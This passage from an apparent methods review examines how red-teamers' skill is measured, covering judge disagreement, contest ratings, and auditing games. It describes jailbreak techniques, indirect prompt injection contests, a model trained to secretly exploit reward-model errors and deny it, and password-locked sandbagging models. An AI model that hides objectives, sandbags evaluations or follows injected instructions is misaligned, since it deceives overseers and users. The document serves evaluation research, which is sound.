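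Chance is a further problem, because people make far fewer attempts than programs do. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty participants had 45 minutes each and made 82 attempts in total, about four each. That would be too few to rank them reliably, though the study was not meant to do so. If one person's attempts work 75 per cent of the time and another's 50 per cent, the weaker will equal or beat the stronger about a third of the time when each makes four attempts. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each would need about 60 attempts, which would take around eleven hours at the participants' pace. The attempts were also unequal in length, ranging from one message to 26. Fourteen had ambiguous results, so the overall success rate was 63 per cent if those count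 as failures and 80 per cent if they count as successes.

People learn during the test, unlike a model that its developers leave unchanged. If a trainee attacks the same goals a second time, a higher success rate may show only that the trainee remembers what worked. Measuring progress requires new goals of equal difficulty, or a rating that adjusts for difficulty.

### Eight judges on the same outputs

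Wan and colleagues looked at how the judge affects attack success rate. In June 2025 they searched the proceedings of the main conferences on language technology, human-computer interaction and AI, found 433 papers and kept 76 that red-team text-based models. Only five of these developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

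Wan and colleagues then ran an experiment with eight judges of the kinds that these papers use. One checked for phrases from a list of refusals and counted any response without one as a successful attack. Three were safety classifiers, and four were GPT-4o with different instructions. They ran two attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 520 harmful requests for each combination of attack and model, and gave all eight judges the 2,080 responses. The first author labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks by hand, and the table shows the results for that attack.

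| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Kappa | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
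| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected if each rater handed out labels at random, at that rater's usual rate, then

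κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. OpenAI Moderation, one of the classifiers, disagreed with the human annotator on 80 of the 1,040 responses, which is 92 per cent agreement. But nearly all the responses were failures, so chance would produce about 90 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903), or about 0.21. A judge that labelled every response a failure would agree with the annotator 95 per cent of the time and have a kappa of 0.

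The lowest and highest rates, 1.9 and 7.7 per cent, are both for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier makes Llama 2 look weaker and OpenAI Moderation makes Llama 3 look weaker, but the human labels show little difference between the two models. Wan and colleagues traced both gaps to the judges' errors on Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 real successes, mostly responses to requests for fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 responses, 32 of which appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. It receives only the response, so it can flag a refusal for mentioning a bomb. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the gap from OpenAI Moderation, the judge that agrees least with the human labels, remains statistically significant.

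The choice of judge matters much less when the difference is large. All eight judges gave the second attack a higher success rate than the first, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A rough judge may likewise be good enough to tell a complete beginner from an expert red-teamer. It will be less useful for telling two competent people apart or noticing a slight improvement in one of them. The judges all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 labelled responses, but 39 of the 48 real successes were among the 112 on which they split. A trainee would therefore get unreliable feedback on successful attacks, which are the responses that matter most.

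Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. For requests about weapons or hacking, the annotator counted a response as harmful if it offered steps towards the goal, even if those steps would not work. Fake news had to be capable of causing harm, so an obvious joke did not count. Other judges apply different standards, and even with a single judge the success rate depends on the cutoff. When Wan and colleagues counted only the top mark on one five-point scale, instead of a 3 or more, the rate fell from 4.6 to 1.3 per cent.

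One person supplied all the study's human labels, so a kappa of 0.81 measures agreement with that person rather than accuracy. The requests were all in English and came from one dataset, the two target models date from 2023 and 2024, and 48 successes are few for comparing eight judges. The four GPT-4o instructions differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. The review leaves out preprints and company reports.

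Nguyen and colleagues found much larger disagreements, using eight attacks on three models. Attacks that translated requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time according to a list of refusal phrases, 62.7 per cent according to a trained classifier, and 2.7 per cent according to a language model that checked how specific and convincing the answers were. In 31 of 50 responses they inspected, the target had only translated the request back into English. The classifier was stricter than the language model on attacks that used a fictional scenario, counting none as successful while the language model counted 37.3 per cent. The ranking of attacks also changed with the number of attempts. On one model, an attack that rephrased the request led the fictional scenario by 32 points. It trailed by 50 points after Nguyen and colleagues gave both the same maximum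 number of responses, although they also changed how the rephrasing attack searched. They do not claim that the differences they found are statistically significant.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), automated judges did only slightly better than chance against human labels. This understates their accuracy across all responses, because people labelled only those that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded many easy refusals. The paper's figures for the size and make-up of the labelled set also contradict each other. Still, in one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack generates up to 10,000 responses per request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. By the same arithmetic as before, a judge that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of harmless responses, at random,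 has a 98 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 392 harmless responses. Using several judges would not prevent every error, because on some requests nearly all of them were wrong.

### How far experts agree about harm

Trainers might prefer to have experts judge the results. Besides kappa, studies of expert agreement use Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC). Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, and it works for any number of raters. The ICC estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the things rated. By common rules of thumb, an alpha below 0.67 is too low to rely on, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and an ICC of 0.75 or more is excellent.

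Experts can agree closely on technical questions. In *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), three authors labelled 1,000 responses to programming requests after discussing the labels and choosing examples, and each pair reached a kappa between 0.91 and 0.95. In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three specialists rated models' responses about chemical and biological dangers, with an ICC of 0.91 for how well the models resisted attack and 0.85 for how harmful the answers were. Agreement was lower on cyber risk in *CyberDualEval* (2026), where three annotators had an average kappa of 0.65, with partial credit for near misses, and an alpha of 0.62. Pairs of annotators gave the same rating only about half the time, although 87 per cent of their ratings were within one step of each other.

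Agreement can be much lower when harm depends on who receives the answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists 90 minutes of training and a detailed rubric, then had them rate 360 AI responses to people with mental health problems on eight factors. The ICC was between 0.09 and 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those on ADHD. Alpha was −0.20, worse than chance, for whether the AI was clear about its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the responses a 2 out of 5 on this factor, and said in an interview that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI deserved a high mark. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.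 More training might not have resolved this, because the psychiatrists understood the task but disagreed about what a good answer was.

Results for other social harms are mixed. *DisaBench* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.63 for whether prompts about disability were harmful and 0.43 to 0.56 for how severe the harm was. For prompts that express pity, kappa was only 0.09. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports alphas between 0.12 and 0.54 among expert reviewers on four measures, each based on only nine items.

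These coefficients are not strictly comparable. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that alpha can be low even when raters nearly always agree, if one answer is much more common than the other. This may partly explain why alpha in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) was 0.82 for ratings of one model and 0.53 for another. Most of the studies also had only three or four raters.

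Raters who give different scores may still rank items in a similar order. In *DisaBench*, the raters' typical scores differed by up to two points, but they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. Jin and colleagues found that their automated judge scored responses 18 to 24 points higher than experts did on a 100-point scale, but ranked them in a broadly similar order. It is therefore best to have the same raters score all the trainees.

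Trainers could borrow a procedure from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans. Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan on an 11-point scale without knowing whether its writer had used an AI model. Another expert stepped in when two scores were at least three points apart. In a training exercise, the experts would score results without knowing which trainee had produced them. However, the rule for settling disputes can change the rate. In *DisaBench*, the share of responses that counted as harmful was 17.5 per cent among those on which both raters agreed, and 23.6 per cent after another rater had settled the disputed ones.

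### What a fixed judge and task set achieve

Organisers can avoid many of these problems by giving everyone the same model, goals, budget and judge. Benchmarks such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT fix the judge for this reason. If one tester then achieves 30 of 50 goals and another achieves 20, the first did not have an easier target or a larger budget. A trainee can also repeat the exercise with similar goals and see whether the rate goes up. This helps with practice and is probably enough to make a fixed set worth having.

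Chouldechova and colleagues object that standardisation is not enough, because a judge can make more mistakes with some methods than with others. If the fixed judge were Nguyen and colleagues' list of refusal phrases, it would count translation as successful 96 per cent of the time, and a trainee would soon discover this and keep submitting garbled translations. Organisers can reduce this risk by checking a sample of each trainee's successes by hand. They could also require trainees to produce several successful responses per goal, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* found makes the results more reliable.

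Even with a perfect judge, success on a set of requests may not capture red-teaming skill. The requests used by Wan and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues name the harm in advance, whereas red-teamers at work often have to discover what could go wrong. The score does not measure whether a tester would have thought of a danger missing from the set, or can tell a serious flaw from a trivial one.

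Both studies used automated attacks, so their results cannot show how human testers would rank or whether that ranking would hold with a different set of goals. An organiser could begin to find out by giving the same testers new goals, a different model and a second judge. If the ranking stayed much the same, the attack success rate would be measuring something about the testers that persists across tests.

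## Competition records and player ratings

Public contests come closer than most paid work to having many people attack the same targets under the same rules. Organisers run them mainly to find weaknesses in models, but the logs also record who succeeded, on which task and after how many tries.

### Estimating each person's effectiveness

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to score individual red-teamers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The Anthropic researchers collected 38,961 attacks from 324 American crowdworkers. A worker talked to an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns, and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. Afterwards the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers randomly assigned twelve versions of the assistant, of three sizes and four types, and did not tell workers which one they had.

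A worker's average result is a poor guide to skill if the worker happened to get an easy assistant. The researchers therefore fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which in simplified form says that for each attack by worker j

score = overall average + uⱼ + assistant + intent + platform + error

The score is either the worker's own rating or a harmlessness score that another language model gave to the assistant's worst reply. The assistant term adjusts for the assistant's size and type, the intent term adjusts for how harmful the worker's stated plan was, and the platform term adjusts for which of two websites the worker came from. The term uⱼ estimates a worker's effectiveness from the difference in scores that persists across that worker's attacks after these adjustments.

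Models of this kind pull the estimates for people with few attacks towards the average, because a short run of successes may be luck. The estimate for a worker with n attacks keeps roughly n / (n + k) of their observed difference from the average, where k is the variance among one person's attacks divided by the variance between people. If k were 9, the estimate would keep 36 per cent of the difference for a worker with a single set of five conversations, and over 98 per cent for one with 600 attacks. About 50 of the workers made about 80 per cent of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30.

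Ganguli and colleagues plot the estimates with 95 per cent confidence intervals and conclude that some workers are particularly effective and others are not, but they give no number for the size of the spread. They made the estimates to check whether differences between workers explained the differences between assistants, and the main results held up. The paper does not examine whether the ranking of workers would hold in a second round.

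The estimates also may not measure skill alone. The model that scored harmlessness was trained on the workers' own choices between replies. The most active workers presumably made most of those choices, so the model may have scored their work according to their own preferences. Most workers were also paid per set of conversations, and some reused a template, changing a word or two each time, to complete more sets. A worker who found an effective template could get a high estimate with very little variety in their conversations.

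### A rating that allows for difficulty

In 2024 the research group LMSYS, known for ranking chatbots by public vote, opened a red-teaming game with a leaderboard for players. In LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena*, a player tries to get a model to say a particular forbidden word. The rating system is an extension of Elo, the system that chess uses. It treats each round as a match between the player and a combination of a model and a prompt, which sets the task. If the player's rating is p, the model's is m and the prompt's is q, then

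P(player wins) = e^p / (e^p + e^(m+q))

A player's chance of winning a round depends only on the gap between the player's rating, p, and the combined rating of the model and prompt, m + q. If the model and prompt are each rated 0.5, their combined rating is 1.0. A player rated 1.0 wins 50 per cent of rounds against them, one rated 2.0 wins e² / (e² + e), or 73 per cent, and one rated 3.0 wins 88 per cent.

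After each round the ratings move towards the result. For the player, the update is

new p = p + η(y − P)

where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the predicted chance of winning, and η sets the size of the step. With η at 0.1, the player rated 2.0 gains about 0.03 for a win, which the system expected, and drops 0.07 for a loss. The ratings of the model and the prompt move by the same amount in the opposite direction.

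LMSYS's version of Elo corrects a serious fault in simple win counts, which overstate the skill of people who play easy rounds. If two players each win half their rounds, one against combinations of model and prompt rated 1.0 and the other against combinations rated 2.0, the second player's rating will be one point higher. Ordinary Elo could do the same by treating each combination as a separate opponent. But with 10 models and 100 prompts, it would have to estimate 1,000 strengths, while LMSYS's version estimates only 110, one for each model and each prompt. LMSYS's version therefore needs fewer rounds and shows whether a combination is hard because of the model or the prompt.

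The saving depends on the assumption that a hard prompt is equally hard on every model. The formula also gives each player a single number for skill. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) points out that researchers have long observed games with cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. It mentions extensions of Elo that describe each player with several numbers. Red-teamers may well need several, because two players with identical ratings could differ in ways a teacher would want to know about. One might be strong against one company's models and weak against another's, while the other player is the reverse.

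The formula has no term for learning either, though its updates let a rating slowly follow a player who improves. Suppose a player rated 1.0 suddenly becomes as good as a 2.0 and keeps meeting combinations worth 1.0. With η at 0.1, the rating takes about 30 rounds to reach 1.5. A larger η would make the rating catch up faster but also vary more with luck. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) describes Glicko, a rating system that deals with learning more directly by treating each player's skill as a quantity that drifts over time.

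According to the same paper, a rating system must above all be accurate, meaning that its ratings help predict contest results. LMSYS's announcement reports no test of whether its ratings do this. Under the announced rules, a forfeited round also counts as a win for the player. This may be a mistake, but if not, players could raise their ratings by giving up. The game covers a small part of red-teaming, since getting a model to say a rude word is very different from discovering that it will help somebody commit a crime. Still, the formula for scoring people is the best in this section because it is the only one that puts players' results and task difficulty on one scale.

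### Contests that were too easy for the best players

In September 2025 HackerOne, a company that arranges for hackers to report security flaws, and Hack The Box, a security training platform, ran a ten-day capture-the-flag contest in AI red-teaming. Players proved that they had solved a task by submitting a secret string. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analysed the logs in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 were active, and all of the active players faced the same eleven tasks. Ninety-eight per cent of them solved the first task, 34 per cent solved the last, and 72 players solved all eleven.

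The 98 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds because the paper counts players as active only if they solved at least one task. This excludes anyone who tried the first task, failed and quit. Of all registered players, 42 per cent solved the first task.

The more serious problem is a ceiling effect, in which the strongest players' scores bunch at the maximum. A third of the active players had a perfect score, and the median was ten out of eleven. The paper describes a split between an elite and a long tail, but the scores can't show whether the elite players are similar in skill or differ as much as the players below them.

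The better players' results differed almost entirely on the last task. By the paper's counts, 123 players solved all ten of the other tasks, and 72 of them also solved the last one. For more than half the field, then, the outcome depended on one yes-or-no result, which luck can easily affect because language models do not always respond to the same message the same way.

A rating formula would not have fixed the problem with the scores. When a player has won every round, a higher rating always fits the results better, so the results put no upper limit on the player's rating. Only harder tasks can set one. A red-teamer who solved all eleven tasks, trained for six months and then repeated the contest could not tell from the new score whether the training had worked.

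The same thing seems to have happened in a much larger contest, which Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The targets were AI agents, which can use software tools as well as talk, and the players had to provoke 44 specified kinds of misbehaviour. Automated judges gave quick verdicts, and human experts at UK AISI handled appeals. Players did not know which company's model they were attacking.

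According to Gray Swan (2025), the top five players each finished with 924 unique breaks and were ranked by speed, while the tenth player had 835. The company does not explain the 924 figure, but it equals 21 times 44. Two of the 22 models were added late in the contest, so the top five had probably broken everything that counted.

Speed is a doubtful way to rank players who have all reached the maximum score. Bozdemir and colleagues found that the median time to solve a first task was about 19 minutes when measured from the moment a player first opened a task, but 13.6 hours when measured from the start of the contest. Rankings based on time since the start of the contest therefore partly reflect players' time zones and when they were free to play.

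Gray Swan has since run a series of contests on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first contest. UK AISI and several AI companies helped design its tasks, and CAISI, UK AISI's American counterpart, helped analyse the results. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

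The design has some good features for comparing people. The organisers gave the models different false names for each player and listed them alphabetically, so the model a player saw first was effectively random. Players could test an attack privately as often as they liked and see the result before submitting it for judging. Nobody came close to the maximum on the most resistant model, which all the players together broke in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. But players chose which models and scenarios to attack, so two people with 50 successes each may have done work of very different difficulty. The paper reports success rates for models and scenarios but does not adjust players' scores with a rating like RedTeam Arena's.

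### Self-reported expertise and contest scores

If contest scores measure skill, people who know more should generally do better. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, using a 24-hour conventional security contest on a university campus. Players attacked ordinary software and puzzles with the help of an AI assistant. Before the contest, 41 of the 95 participants reported their knowledge of the subject areas and how many security problems they had solved with AI. People competed in teams, but the researchers calculated individual scores.

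Players who reported a lot of both kinds of expertise generally scored highest. Experience of contests mattered less. Eight of the ten highest scorers in the study had attended no more than two contests before, and four were attending their first. This fits Ericsson's criticism that experience is a poor substitute for measured performance. It is also reassuring about contests, because it suggests that a newcomer who knows the field can do well without knowing the tricks of the format.

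I would not put much weight on the finer results. Tang and colleagues report that 64 per cent of people with little security expertise but plenty of AI experience reached intermediate or high scores. They infer that skill with AI can partly make up for missing knowledge. That may be right, but their participant counts appear to put only three people in that group, and 64 per cent of three is not a whole number.

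Self-reports are a weak standard. *Challenges Arising from Prerequisite Testing in Cybersecurity Games* (2017) describes a stronger design, in which 67 students and professionals took a knowledge test and completed a self-assessment before playing a security game. The researchers used both results to model the players' scores and the number of levels they finished. Organisers of AI red-teaming contests could easily do the same. This would show whether contest scores correlate with knowledge, but not whether they correlate with good work on the job.

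### Automated and manual attempts

A contest that allows players to write programs may measure something different from one in which they type every message. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 tasks over 400 days on Crucible, a free practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time and manual ones 47.6 per cent.

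These success rates are per case, not per message, and only about 2 per cent of all messages worked. Mulla and colleagues counted each pairing of a user with a task as one case, and counted it as a success if the user ever solved the task. They classed a case as automated if any part of it was. Of the 347 automated cases, 187 were hybrids, in which the user attacked the task both by hand and by program. Hybrids succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, and purely automated cases 76.9 per cent.

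The gap does not show that a given red-teamer would gain 22 points by writing a script. Users chose their own method, and those who automated could program and cared enough about the task to make the effort, qualities that probably helped them anyway. Mulla and colleagues also could not observe directly who was using a program, so they inferred it from behaviour, starting from rules that labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. A person who gave up after three messages therefore counts as a manual failure. The researchers acknowledge that their method probably labels some manual sessions as automated. They also acknowledge that people are more likely to automate when a task is hard, which could make automation look less effective in the overall comparison.

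Much of the difference probably comes from the number of attempts. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. If every message had the same independent 2 per cent chance of working, eight messages would succeed at least once about 15 per cent of the time, and 472 would succeed almost always. The real gap is much smaller, partly because almost no message works on some tasks. People working by hand also seem to use their few attempts well. When they succeeded, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated approaches, although this comparison has the same bias, because people don't automate tasks they have already solved.

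Whether a contest should allow automation depends on the job it is supposed to represent. Professional red-teamers use programs, so a ban would make the tasks less realistic. But if automation is allowed, a trainee's score may rise because of a better script, without any improvement in their judgement about what to try. Tang and colleagues ran AI agents without human help on the tasks from the contest they studied, and the best agent would have come second overall. If players can enter with such an agent, the organisers may be ranking software. With separate divisions for manual and automated play, players would at least know which skill they were practising.

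### What a rank mixes with skill

Nobody knows how many hours most of these contestants put in. The typical Crucible user made 18 attempts and the most active made 37,698. In the prompt injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They attribute this to skill, but time spent may explain part of it. A table of total breaks doesn't account for time, so a good red-teamer with a full-time job can easily finish below a mediocre one with a free month.

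A fixed limit on time or messages is a better remedy than dividing successes by attempts, but most of the contests described here don't set one. Dividing by attempts would not solve the problem, because it would penalize people for exploring. Someone who tries twenty strange ideas and finds one new weakness may have done better work than someone who repeats a known attack twenty times.

A count of successes also depends on whether similar attacks are counted separately. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of successful attacks with nearly identical wording. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person, which together worked on nine models and in 21 scenarios. That person might deserve credit for 63 breaks or for one very good idea. A company measuring its exposure may care about all 63 attacks, but a trainer would probably care more about the idea, since finding it took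 much more skill than reusing it.

Prizes influence what players do. Gray Swan divided $171,800 among 161 winners in its 2025 contest, rewarding the total number of breaks, speed, and being the first to break a particular model in a particular way. The player in fourth place overall won about $9,260, more than anyone else in the top ten and nearly $2,000 more than the player in first place. The prizes rewarded different kinds of success and produced different rankings, so an employer who looked only at the overall table would miss those differences.

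Such prizes can also distract players from useful work. Kalkar and colleagues advised against paying evaluators by the number of failures they find, and contests do something similar. None of the main prizes goes to the player who correctly reports that a model resisted attack, explains why an attack worked, or notices a danger the organisers didn't list. Contests therefore measure part of a red-teamer's job and hardly any of an evaluator's.

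Entrants are also an unrepresentative sample of red-teamers, because they volunteer and the ones who do badly tend to leave. On Crucible, 41 per cent of users never solved a task. Someone who finishes in the middle of a field of enthusiasts might be well above or well below the average professional, and the contest can't show which. Some organisers select people before they start. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic had a language model grade applicants to a red-teaming programme on effort, skill and ethics, and then invited those with high grades. Such selection makes sense if the purpose is to find flaws, but it narrows the range of ability, which makes differences between participants harder to measure.

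### Whether the same people would win again

None of the contest reports described here gives a test-retest reliability or checks criterion validity by following contestants into professional work. This is understandable, because the organisers were mostly studying models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents contests as a way to assess the security of AI systems and discusses what they can teach about models and attacks, but it does not propose using them to grade players.

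Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect more than luck. In the contest run by HackerOne and Hack The Box, 59 per cent of the players who had solved all ten other tasks also solved the last one. Of the 94 who had missed at least one, 47 tried the last task and only two solved it. Results on the other ten tasks therefore predicted the result on the last one very well. But players did all the tasks within the same ten days, and a player with plenty of time would do well on everything. The paper also uses "players" and "teams" for the same 217 entrants, so some of the consistency may come from groups rather than individuals.

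Organisers could learn more from records they already have. They could split the tasks of a finished contest into two random halves, score each player on both, and calculate the correlation r between the halves. A standard formula then estimates the reliability of the full contest:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If scores on the two halves of the contest correlated at 0.5, the full contest would have a reliability of about 0.67, which is enough to tell strong players from weak ones but not to rank players of similar ability. The calculation would take little work. It would measure consistency only within one contest, and a high figure could still reflect how much free time players had rather than their skill.

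To measure stability over months, researchers need players who return for later rounds. They may already have them, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the testing of a new AI model, says that the prompt injection contest ran again in the first quarter of 2026 and then in April, June, July and August. If the players who led one round usually led the next, that would be the first good evidence of a lasting difference in skill. Raw scores are not comparable between rounds, because Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each one. A player with 60 breaks in one round and 40 in the next may have become worse or met harder targets. Ranks among the players who took part in both rounds would be more informative.

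Targets will probably keep getting harder to break. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) forecasts from experiments with automated attackers that any attacker of fixed ability, such as a human, will succeed less often as models improve. Under the RedTeam Arena formula, if a model's rating rises from 0.5 to 1.5 while the prompt's rating stays at 0.5, the win rate of a player rated 2.0 falls from 73 to 50 per cent, even though the player has lost no skill. Trainees who improve at the same rate as the models will see no change in their win rate, and may conclude that the training is useless.

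The formula can correct for this only if something links the old rounds to the new. It determines only the differences between ratings, so adding one point to every player and every model would leave all the predictions unchanged. If an organiser replaces all the models and prompts at once, the returning players are the only link, and their skill may have changed. Keeping a few old models and unpublished tasks in every round would give the scale a fixed point, though the organiser would have to retire the tasks gradually as players learned them.

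Evidence that contest results predict professional performance will be harder to get. Gray Swan and UK AISI offered fast-tracked job interviews to the top ten players of the 2025 contest, so both seem to believe that the results have some predictive value. They could record what any players they hire go on to find, but ten people are too few for a reliable answer, and the top five have the same score. A proper study would also need to hire or follow people from the middle of the table, and compare everyone's findings on systems of similar difficulty. Until somebody does that, a high place in a contest is good evidence that a person can break models under that contest's rules, but only suggestive evidence of how they would perform in a job.

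## Exercises with planted faults

Players in a contest know what they have to make a model do. Evaluators often have the harder task of finding out whether anything is wrong with a model at all, and with an ordinary model nobody can mark their answer. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and another investigates without knowing what it is. The first team can then mark every conclusion, including a mistaken "nothing found". Radiology and airport screening also use planted cases.

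### Making sure the answer key is right

A model trained to have a flaw may not have it. In the sandbagging game of Taylor and colleagues, the red team, which built the models, had to prove each case of sandbagging with the password. On at least one test, the model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it. The gain also had to be statistically significant over 100 questions by McNemar's test, which considers only the questions where the two results differ. By this test, a 10-point gain is significant if the password corrects 15 answers and spoils 5, but not if it corrects 25 and spoils 15.

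Proving that a model is clean is harder, because nobody has a reliable way to show that a model has lost an ability and is not hiding it. The rules therefore allowed a clean model to score at most five points below the model the red team made it from. Training lowered two of the clean models' scores on a hacking test by about ten points, so the red team left that test out for those two.

### Anthropic's game with a hidden objective

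Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which the planted flaw was a hidden motive. AI companies often train a chatbot with the help of a reward model, a second model that grades the chatbot's answers roughly as people would. The organisers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on documents that presented these errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

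The organisers trained the model to exploit 47 errors and held back five others to check the answer key. The model also exploited errors they had not trained it to exploit, which was evidence that it had an objective and not just 47 separate bad habits. The only thing the errors have in common is that the documents said reward models would like the results, so the organisers concluded that the model's general aim was to please reward models. They also trained it never to admit this aim, because the first version admitted it readily.

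Four teams then investigated. Their access to the model and its training data varied, and one team received none of the data. After a period of open-ended investigation, the organisers told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team had to explain its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To be right, a team had to say that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models, and had to identify the 52 errors.

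The teams chatted with the model, asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), and started its replies with words that might lead it to reveal a secret. Three teams gave the correct answer, and the team without the training data failed. The successful teams found the small part of the data that described the errors, after which they could read the list or ask the model for it.

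The best team found the crucial documents with 90 minutes of one researcher's work. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can interpret. Anthropic later discovered that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same query, found the documents just as well, so the fast time is weak evidence of unusual skill with the tool.

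The result is also weak evidence of which team was best. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to data, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without data. The successful teams' accounts make it much more likely that access to the data decided the outcome, in which case the game measured access rather than skill. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, and notes that a real model's faults may not have a neat explanation in its training data.

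The game's stated aim was practice. Anthropic compares it to the capture-the-flag contests that security experts use to rehearse their skills, and reports that it gave the researchers practical experience. That is plausible, since they had a clear goal and a correct answer to compare with their own. But each team played only once, and nobody measured whether the players did better on their next audit.

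### Telling sandbagging models from decoys

Anthropic's teams had only one model and knew something was wrong with it, so they could not raise a false alarm about a clean one. Taylor and colleagues included clean models for this reason. Their blue team, which did the detecting, got only one of the five models right in the first phase. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, but nobody told it how it had done. The table shows the probability it gave each model of being a sandbagger.

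| Model | What the red team had made | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger: imitates a weaker model on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger: underperforms on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean: overuses double negatives, repeats answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean: sometimes switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean: a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

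The decoys worked well. Oak had the same odd habits as Baobab, so the blue team could not use those habits to tell the two apart. Yew was made by adding layers that did nothing to a copy of the small model the blue team used as a trustworthy reference. The blue team still found Yew suspicious, for example when it repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected a larger model to do better.

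In the first phase the blue team mainly read transcripts, with the help of software, and tried different prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether a model's scores would jump. Clean models sometimes improved as much as sandbagging ones, and the team never found a principled way to tell the two apart. The team also used deception probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. The probes pointed strongly to Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. The team reported that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit for release.

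Even the single success of the first phase was partly luck. The team was 75 per cent sure that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking tasks, which was correct, but 92 per cent sure that it was also sandbagging on a set of reasoning tasks, which was wrong. If an examiner marks only the verdict on each model, an auditor can get full credit for the wrong reason. Marking each combination of model and test would reveal the mistake.

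In the second phase the team trained each model on one worked solution to a test question and looked for a large improvement. Cedar improved sharply on test after test, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The team also lowered its estimate of the probability that Maple was sandbagging to just under 50%. But it ran out of time before trying this method on Yew or on the hacking tasks. The researchers later found that one example would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 points. Baobab improved by 10 points on a science test, so the team continued to suspect it wrongly. In the end the team caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged two of the three clean models.

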